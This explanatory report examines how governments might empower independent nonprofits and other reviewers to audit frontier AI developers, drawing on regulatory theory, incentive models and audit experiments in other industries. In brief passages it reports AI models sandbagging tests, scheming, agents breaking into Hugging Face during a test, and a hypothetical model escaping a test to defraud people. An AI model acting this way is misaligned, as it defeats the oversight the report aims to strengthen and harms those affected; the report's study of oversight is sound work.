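# Government-empowered review of AI developers by independent nonprofits: models, limits and precedents

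## Outside review of AI developers, and what government can add to it

In an outside review of an AI developer, a separate organisation examines a company that builds highly capable AI models. Reviewers may test a model, read internal records, interview staff, or judge whether the company's safety plans are good enough. So far, most have worked under private contracts, which a company is free to refuse. Review becomes government-empowered when the state gives the reviewer something a contract cannot reliably provide, such as official standing or a right to see information the company would rather withhold. The better-known alternatives are to leave safety to the companies or to send in government inspectors.

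A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Where the frontier lies depends on who draws it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw it by capability and count any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Laws usually go by revenue and by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, because officials can check those more easily. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends, so it is advocacy as well as a survey.)

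Most of these companies have a safety framework, a set of written rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, prototyped the idea behind many of them, which is that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must take certain precautions. California requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill on AI auditors.

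The public cannot tell from a company's published rules whether the company follows them. Readers would need to know the conditions under which the company ran its tests, whether the results apply to real use, and whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues find that public documents rarely give that much detail, and some mention outside testers without naming them. Part of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon would be useful to people who want to build one.

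Buying access to the product does not close the gap either, because customers see only the finished model with its safeguards on, and never the models that a developer uses only in-house. A model may also perform badly on purpose in tests, and someone who sees only its answers will struggle to tell whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. Testing the finished model can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, argued in September that checks on the final version could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

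### Who does the reviewing

An evaluator is an outside reviewer whose main work is testing AI models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations provide most of its funding. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

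Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, covered strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo began under a nonprofit but has not been a nonprofit since January 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for others to use in evaluations, including software for monitoring agents and interpreting a model's inner workings. Both developers and governments use its tools. AVERI, a newer nonprofit, campaigns for external audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

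Governments also test AI models themselves. In the US, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); a presidential order of September 2026 prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News'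 *AP sources* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before their release.

### Three kinds of review

Model testing measures what a model can do or tends to do. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework or the law. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it fully.

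An invented developer, Larkspur, has a framework that requires staff to test each new model with 200 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. Larkspur may sell the model with ordinary safeguards if it gets fewer than 60% right, and must add special filters otherwise. The latest model gets 108 right, or 54%. Staff tested the correct version, kept the records and obtained the safety committee's signature. A compliance auditor reviews the files and passes Larkspur.

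An adequacy assessor looks at the same files and finds that the model declined to answer 40 of the questions, and that staff marked these as wrong. It got 67.5% of the other 160 right, so a user who got around the refusals would have a more knowledgeable assistant than the official score suggests. Nobody at Larkspur can explain why 60% should be the danger threshold, or how multiple-choice answers relate to coaching a novice through laboratory work. Larkspur fails the adequacy assessment even though it broke no rules. A model tester might have measured the model's knowledge with the refusals removed, without reading the framework. That measurement would help both of the other reviewers, but it would not be enough to answer either one's question.

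In practice people use "audit" for all of this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to compare its conduct with its own policies, regulation and the industry's best practice. Their definition therefore covers compliance and much of adequacy. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a legislative proposal that leans towards adequacy. An evaluator would review the rigour of a developer's risk report and state whether it disagreed with the report's assessment of the overall level of risk.

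Reviews differ in rigor as well as in subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, so a company that hid something could still receive a clean report. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, the paper placed the best existing work at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

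### What a government can lend

A government can supply five things, and it can supply any one of them without the rest.

Recognition gives customers, courts and insurers a reason to trust a reviewer they cannot judge for themselves. The mildest form of recognition is a public register. California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates one for AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. For instance, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Breaking the rules is grounds for removal from the register, according to CalMatters' bill summary. Accreditation is a formal finding, by a public or authorised body, that a reviewer is competent and independent. A licence goes further, because without one the work is illegal or does not count. American bills often use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an outside reviewer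 that a government has designated or licensed as qualified to assess AI risk. California's SB 813, also signed that September, sets up a voluntary framework for IVOs, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

Developers may not want an accredited reviewer's services, so a government can also require them to undergo review. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator within six months of a law's passage. A government could impose such a duty without an accreditation scheme, but someone would still have to decide who counts as qualified.

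The third thing is a right of access, because the duty is worth little if the company decides what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's list includes the unredacted risk report, the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Some reviewers want more. An embedded reviewer works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the letter and reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard from evaluators that they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

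Her remark suggests that reviewers need protection. A law could stop a developer from shutting out a reviewer over an unwelcome finding, or from using a confidentiality clause to suppress it. Reviewers may also face lawsuits, since a tester who defeats a model's safeguards may breach the terms of use or even an anti-hacking law. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that shield good-faith reviewers from liability if they follow established practice. Individuals need protection too. California's SB 53, the law that requires developers to publish their frameworks, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks from frontier models (California Governor's Office, 2025), and AB 1405 forbids auditing firms to retaliate against their own whistleblowers.

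Finally, government can attach legal consequences to the findings. Without them, a damning report may only embarrass a company. Consequences can punish failure or reward success. At the severe end, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be blocked or reversed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An early version of SB 813 would instead have rewarded certified companies with protection from some legal risk, an idea that Axios' *Bill spotlight* traces to the nonprofit Fathom and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Under a rule of deemed compliance, a private reviewer's approval counts as meeting a government requirement. That makes the approval worth a good deal of money to the company, and it means the state in effect adopts any mistake the reviewer makes.

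### The range of arrangements

Different mixtures of these powers produce a range that runs from no outside check at all to a government inspectorate.

| Arrangement | Who decides that a review takes place | Who picks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer, which checks itself | No outside reviewer |
| Voluntary review | The developer | The developer |
| Mandated review, developer's choice | The law | The developer, perhaps from an approved list |
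| Mandated review, assigned reviewer | The law | A public or neutral body |
| Direct agency oversight | The agency | The agency, which uses its own staff |

Federal arrangements in the United States are still largely voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies signed a White House accord under which they are to commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. The accord is voluntary and, in words quoted by Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), "morally binding", so no court will enforce it. CAISI's testing belongs in the same row of the table because, although government employees do the work, they do it under agreements with the developers. Direct agency oversight requires powers that a company cannot decline.

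Once the law requires a review, the main dispute is over who chooses the reviewer. In other fields, the reviewed company usually chooses and pays its own reviewer, an arrangement known as developer-pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Because the fee would be opt-in, the plan is not fully compulsory like the version in the table. The paper's claim that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or vendors they select is a fair description of the private market, but slightly too strong given the work of CAISI and the AI Security Institute.

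Real proposals can also fit more than one row. Amodei models his on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has inspectors and can ground aircraft, but he would have qualified third parties do the testing. Agencies can also hire outside experts. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

### What "nonprofit" means in law

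A nonprofit may charge fees, pay good salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it cannot distribute profits to owners. It has no shareholders with a claim on the surplus, and must use it for the organisation's purposes. Many nonprofits also obtain tax exemption, which is a separate status and not a requirement for being a nonprofit.

Apollo's conversion is an example of the rule. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must define a social good when it incorporates (Fortune, 2025) and that can have investors and pay them. It could not simply take what the nonprofit had built, so the new company hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it at that price. The money left in the nonprofit is to keep serving its mission. Apollo Research (2026) said it converted mainly because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit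 could serve. It has reserved board seats for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and it is building a separate business that sells safety products, starting with tools to monitor AI agents.

Nonprofit status alone does not make a reviewer independent. A nonprofit cannot distribute profits, but it can live on fees from the companies it reviews. METR refuses company money because of its own policy, not because it is a nonprofit. A nonprofit that depends on one large client could be more timid in its reviews than a commercial firm with fifty clients.

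Legislators have mostly focused on conflicts of interest and left the reviewer's corporate form open. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 defined an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation. A draft bill in the Virginia General Assembly would have let any licensed "person or entity" serve as an IVO. Under Anthropic's proposal, likewise, the evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review would have no major conflicts. A law limited to nonprofits would admit METR and Transluce but exclude Apollo, whose staff did much the same testing before and after its conversion from a nonprofit.

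## Why delegate review, and what theory says can go wrong

The case for having people outside government review companies, rather than sending government inspectors, predates AI and starts from how little a visiting official can see. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), drew on interviews with more than 200 executives at multinational companies. At one drug factory in Australia, a single government inspector visited for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. The American parent company's compliance team, usually three people, came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. Company inspectors could also run tests that government inspectors had no legal authority to run. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would notice.

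Braithwaite concluded that companies are often better able than governments to police company conduct, but not necessarily more willing. He proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes rules to fit its own business and an agency approves them or sends them back. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The company also sets up an independent inspection unit, and government inspectors spend most of their time checking that unit. The unit's director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the unit, and failing to do so is a crime.

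Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that rules for one company can change faster than rules for a whole industry. If scientists discover that a chemical causes cancer, the agency can immediately tell every firm to write a stricter rule, and the willing firms can start following theirs while the agency argues with the rest. That speed would be useful in AI, where methods change within months. California's SB 53 already requires developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. Braithwaite's scheme would also give an official the power to reject a weak framework, which amounts to an adequacy assessment by the state.

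### Putting a private body in between

An official who judges safety frameworks needs to understand the technology nearly as well as the people who wrote them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into working tests, while the industry bodies that have the skill answer to no electorate. They propose a regulatory market, in which the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, to work out how to achieve it. AI developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

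In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing organisation. A panel of experts would license an organisation only if its approval of a model justified high confidence that the model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The testers could choose their own methods, and the panel would keep checking their results. Testers would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence would require the same outcome from all of them.

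A market is meant to draw investors and engineers into building better tools for oversight. Hadfield and Clark argue that such innovation is "just not what the public sector is good at". Britain's well-staffed AI Security Institute is a reason to doubt that this is always true, but the troubles of its American counterpart make the claim worth taking seriously.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. Their second argument is about concentration of power, and would hold even if a government agency were excellent. Governments will regulate AI, enforce the law and make national security policy, so if they also did all the auditing, one institution would hold a great deal of power over the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that private organisations carry out the audits, while government sets minimum standards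 for their competence and independence, accredits or supervises them, and punishes negligent or misleading work. Brundage and colleagues reject a purely private system, which they expect would decay into perfunctory auditing.

### Legal protection as the reward

Hadfield and Clark would compel developers to take part, while Dean Ball, then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, would offer them legal protection for volunteering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that volunteered for certification would have a yearly audit. Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them, but nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

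Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and a power company is liable for a badly maintained line but not for what customers do with the electricity. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so almost any misuse of an AI model might count as foreseeable. Without a shield, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Ball adds that only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

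Under Ball's proposal, a developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, and it would lose the shield if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also offers weaker versions. The shield might cover only harms below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The first version of California's SB 813 also offered a shield, but only if the AI was certified by a designated private body at the time of the injury, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law firm Pillsbury described the shield as an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise in court.

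Lawsuits are a second check on developers, and they work even when the reviewer has made a mistake. A liability shield removes that check in the cases where review has failed, and leaves the victim to bear the loss. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certified companies would have to meet a higher standard than the industry norm, so there would be less risk overall. That is a good answer if certificates are reliable, but otherwise the public has given up its right to sue and received little in return.

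### When honesty pays

In the standard inspection game, a mathematical model of a firm that may cheat and an inspector who may check, heavier fines do not reduce cheating. The firm cheats just often enough to make checking worth the inspector's trouble, so the rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs and rewards. A heavier fine only leads the inspector to check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same pattern for an AI model that solves problems and another that audits it. A law that fixed the timing of inspections would weaken the effect, which depends on the inspector being free to skip them. Still, the result is a good reason to look closely at what the reviewer stands to gain and lose, rather than relying on heavy fines for developers.

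Suppose a reviewer has found a serious danger and must decide whether to put it in the report. Four quantities matter:

- *F* is the surplus, after costs, that the reviewer expects from future work on this developer.
- *a* is the amount by which an adverse report raises the probability of losing that work.
- *q* is the probability that a danger left out of the report later comes to light and leads back to the reviewer.
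- *P* is the penalty the reviewer then suffers, including fines, damages and lost business.

A reviewer that cares only about money reports the danger only if the expected penalty for hiding it (*q* × *P*) is greater than the expected loss from revealing it (*a* × *F*).

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer with the biology test, chooses and pays a reviewer called Harrow. In this invented example, future work for Larkspur is worth $6 million to Harrow. An adverse report would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, so reporting the danger would cost Harrow $3 million on average. If Harrow hides the danger, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and losing $10 million, which is $1 million on average. Harrow is therefore $2 million better off, on average, hiding the danger. To reverse that, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million, or the chance of exposure would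 have to exceed 30%.

The table applies the same numbers to other arrangements, on the assumption that Harrow's future work for all clients, including Larkspur, is worth $30 million. If Harrow lost its licence, it is assumed to lose all of that as well as the $10 million.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
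| Larkspur chooses and pays | $3 million | $1 million | No |
| A common fund pays, but Larkspur chooses | $3 million | $1 million | No |
| A common fund pays and chooses, and companies have a little influence over it (*a* = 10 points) | $0.6 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A lottery assigns the reviewer | None | $1 million | Yes |
| Larkspur chooses and pays, and the government always revokes the licence of a reviewer caught hiding a danger | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |
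| The same, but the government revokes only half the time | $3 million | $2.5 million | No |

Pooling developers' payments does not by itself remove a reviewer's incentive to please the developer it reviews, because that incentive depends on who decides on the next job. If developers all pay into a fund but Larkspur still picks its reviewer, Harrow has as much reason as before to keep Larkspur happy.

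A lottery removes Larkspur's say in who reviews it, but somebody still has to decide which reviewers are in the draw, and that decision can put similar pressure on Harrow. If an adverse report raised Harrow's chance of being removed from the list by only four percentage points, Harrow would risk 4% of its $30 million, or $1.2 million, which would make silence more profitable again.

A revocable licence instead increases the penalty for hiding a danger. It deters a reviewer with many clients more than a reviewer with one, which is a problem in an industry with so few frontier developers. If Larkspur were Harrow's only client, hiding the danger would cost Harrow $1.6 million on average, even if revocation were certain, while reporting it would still cost $3 million. The government must also be willing to revoke the licence. In the table's example, reporting the danger costs less than hiding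 it only if the government revokes in more than two-thirds of proven cases.

A liability shield makes that harder, because reviewers could charge more for a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits. If the shield doubled the value of all Harrow's work, the government would have to revoke its licence in more than five-sixths of cases. But the government might well become more reluctant to do so, because under Ball's plan revoking a reviewer's licence removes the legal protection from every developer the reviewer has certified.

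The model also assumes that Harrow has found the danger. Looking for it costs money, and a reviewer can avoid awkward discoveries by not looking very hard. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government might pay reviewers to look. In its model, a bounty for each unsafe company caught backfires, because companies can see whether a reviewer has invested in good tests, and many behave safely only if it has. The diligent reviewer then catches nobody, earns no bounty and cannot cover the cost of its tests. The government does better to pay every reviewer except those it finds have missed something they should have caught.

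Bova and colleagues stress that this scheme needs a government able to detect the dangers that reviewers miss. Their simulations also use 50 reviewers and 50 AI companies, a far more crowded market than the frontier. And they find that stronger deterrence often slows companies whose work carries little risk. Reviewers could add to this problem, because one that would be ruined by missing a danger but not penalized for a false alarm will be tempted to call everything dangerous.

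### Whether nonprofit status solves the problem

A nonprofit may be less exposed to this arithmetic because it has no owners to pocket Larkspur's fees. The best-known theory of why nonprofits exist gives this idea some support. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that they arise where buyers cannot judge what they are getting. For example, someone who pays to feed hungry people in a distant country cannot easily see whether the food arrived. A for-profit company could send less and give its owners the savings. A nonprofit has less incentive to skimp, which gives donors more reason to trust it.

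The theory fits AI review well when the person paying wants the truth. A foundation that gives money to METR cannot check METR's experiments, much like a donor who buys food for strangers and cannot check that it arrives. Larkspur, by contrast, can judge the work fairly well and may prefer a lenient report. The public cannot judge the work, but it is not the customer. Hansmann explains why a nonprofit is less likely to cheat its customer, whereas the worry about developer-pays review is that the reviewer will be too eager to please its customer.

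Refusing company money, as METR does, removes the motive to protect fees but leaves others. The most important is the need for access, which Brundage and colleagues note depends on companies' goodwill. In the model, *F* then stands for the value of being given access again, which a devoted nonprofit may set very high. If its staff believe that their tests could prevent a catastrophe, they may tone down one report so that they can test the next AI model.

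A reviewer wants the public to think it fearless and developers to think it reasonable, but the same report can improve its reputation with one group and damage it with the other. Donors may also prefer certain findings. Some may hold shares in AI companies, while others give because they think AI is extremely dangerous and may be disappointed by a reassuring result. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that the group takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers. Such a rule excludes company money, but the philanthropists who provide funding instead may still have strong convictions about AI.

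A reviewer's staff may also hesitate to offend a future employer, since people who understand frontier models have often worked for a frontier developer or would like to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and reviewers in either direction. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off reviewers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. All of these measures make it harder to hire people who know what to look for.

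Nonprofit status can weaken the deterrent effect of a fine, because a nonprofit has no owners who would lose money and could dismiss the managers responsible. The fine instead reduces its budget for the next year's research. Few nonprofits could pay the damages from a disaster, though the same is true of small commercial reviewers.

The first version of SB 813 would have assigned certification to nonprofit panels, according to Senator McNerney's office, but the June 2026 draft also allowed companies to do it. In theory, little is lost by this change, because choosing the reviewer independently does more to keep reviews honest than restricting the reviewer's legal form. A ban on distributing profits may still help when a public fund pays for the reviews and cannot easily judge their quality.

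### Capture and the race to the bottom

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that encourage it: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AI meets all three. These conditions make capture more likely for government inspectors as well as private reviewers, so they are not by themselves a reason to prefer direct agency oversight.

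Ayres and Braithwaite modelled capture as a shift in what the regulator cares about. In their game, the best result comes when a firm honours the spirit of the rules and the regulator overlooks technicalities. Each side can gain in the short run by cheating, but the firm refrains because it knows the regulator will retaliate. Lobbying can make the regulator care so much about the firm's costs that it would rather tolerate cheating than retaliate, and the firm can then cheat freely.

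Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. It would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same right to prosecute. They accept that industry can capture these groups too, so they want the position to be contestable, with rival groups able to see what deals the current one has made and ready to replace it. They don't propose another overseer above the group, because that overseer would need overseeing as well. Contestability is difficult in AI, where a reviewer may have seen details of weapons risks or trade secrets that its rivals should not see. A workable version might let rivals see the reviewer's contract, methods and conclusions while withholding sensitive details.

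Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might help their clients cheat, but reply that the government can monitor results and revoke licences, that competing regulators have a motive to expose one another, and that supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. The last point may be right for banks or employers that use AI. But so few companies develop frontier AI that a healthy market for review might have more reviewers than companies to review. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI.

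In a race to the bottom, developers choose the most lenient reviewer and the others relax their standards to win them back. Ball's answer is a collective penalty. If a lax reviewer certifies a company whose model then causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the reviewer's licence, and the reviewer's other clients lose their legal protection too. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a reviewer with careless clients. But Ball calls this a blunt instrument and means it for serious misconduct, so it would do little to deter a reviewer that was only somewhat too lenient.

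Hadfield and Clark's defence is that the licence holds every regulator to the same outcome. That works when the outcome is frequent enough to count, as with car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reviewer's clients carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% for the first group and 82% for the second, so a clean decade would give the government almost no evidence of which reviewer was better. That is why the biological weapons example relies on a panel to judge what deserves "high confidence", which requires much of the expertise that the government was assumed to lack.

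BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to SB 813 partly because designating reviewers before their methods mature could favour particular tests and benchmarks. Hadfield and Clark's design licenses reviewers based on their results and lets methods compete. This answers part of the objection, but only if the panel can recognise a good result from an unfamiliar method.

Most of this depends on numbers that theory cannot supply, such as how often a developer drops a reviewer after bad news and how often a hidden danger comes to light. The model also leaves out the fact that some reviewers will report honestly at a loss because they take pride in the work. It cannot predict whether an official will revoke the licence of a reviewer on which several powerful companies rely. Researchers have gathered evidence on some of these questions in other industries by changing who pays the inspector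 and measuring the effect on the reports.

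## Experiments and statistics on inspectors paid by those they inspect

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with severe air and water pollution. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator.

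Many auditors were evidently skipping the required measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while visiting a textile factory and taking all the measurements cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

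*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. All 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions took part. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
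|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it can agree | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight of any kind | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeat checks |

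Near the end of the trial, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the usual system without telling the auditors, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. For dust and soot in chimney gas, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a passing number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

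The reform cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, since suspiciously many dust readings still fell just below the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more willing to report a violation at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. So the reform changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest firms.

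About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. The average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

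The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains why. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up, but the others still had little reason to.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to try each separately, so it cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Some weaker evidence exists on the other two changes, accuracy pay and repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants just as accuracy pay began, but something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at their ordinary clients after a recent repeat check, apparently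 because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the elements depend on one another. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could still shop for a lenient one, as the invented figures for Larkspur and Harrow also implied. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, and higher pay without repeat checks would leave room for bribes. The Gujarat experiment therefore does not show that random assignment or a central fund would work alone.

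The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking if it had run longer. The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### Payment and familiarity

The other studies are observational, so they show correlations without proving causation. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. The factories supplied multinational companies, which required them to follow a code of conduct. The buyer paid for some inspections and the factory for others. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid.

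They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male. The first two findings suggest that a review system needs reviewers who are experienced in the job but unfamiliar with the client. One way to provide them could be to keep the same reviewing organisation but rotate the people it sends.

The main weakness is that nobody rechecked the factories. A short list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory, and factories that pay for their own inspections may differ from the rest. All the data also came from one auditing firm, though it is among the largest. Still, the result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat, which did include a recheck.

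Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency that charged them and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In the model of Harrow's incentives, this is the effect of a larger *F*, the value of future work from the client.

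Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they had other profitable services to sell to the client. This is a reason for caution about evaluators that also sell products to developers, as Apollo plans to do.

### Whether competition makes reviewers better

The largest study of competition among inspectors gives little support to Hadfield and Clark's hope that rival regulators would expose one another's failings. In New York State, licensed garages test whether cars' emissions controls are working. The state fixes the price, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

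In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They estimated that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for differences in the cars and their neighbourhoods. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. The first nearby rival seems to have about three times the average effect.

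Nobody retested these cars. Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from the pass rates, and they accept that they cannot definitively show cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Three further comparisons make their explanation more convincing:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours.
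- The rules made it easier to cheat on cars built before 2001. Competition raised the pass rate for those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition made no clear difference to their results.

The second comparison is encouraging because it suggests that a test that is hard to manipulate can protect an inspector from commercial pressure. But new garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Most new garages closed within two years, so they had little time to build a loyal clientele. AI evaluators are also young organisations, and their tests depend far more on judgement than a plug-in emissions check does.

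In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages. These audits, together with customer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend another 109. This is some evidence that governments are willing to revoke licences, but closing one garage among thousands is much easier than closing one of the few organisations able to assess a frontier model.

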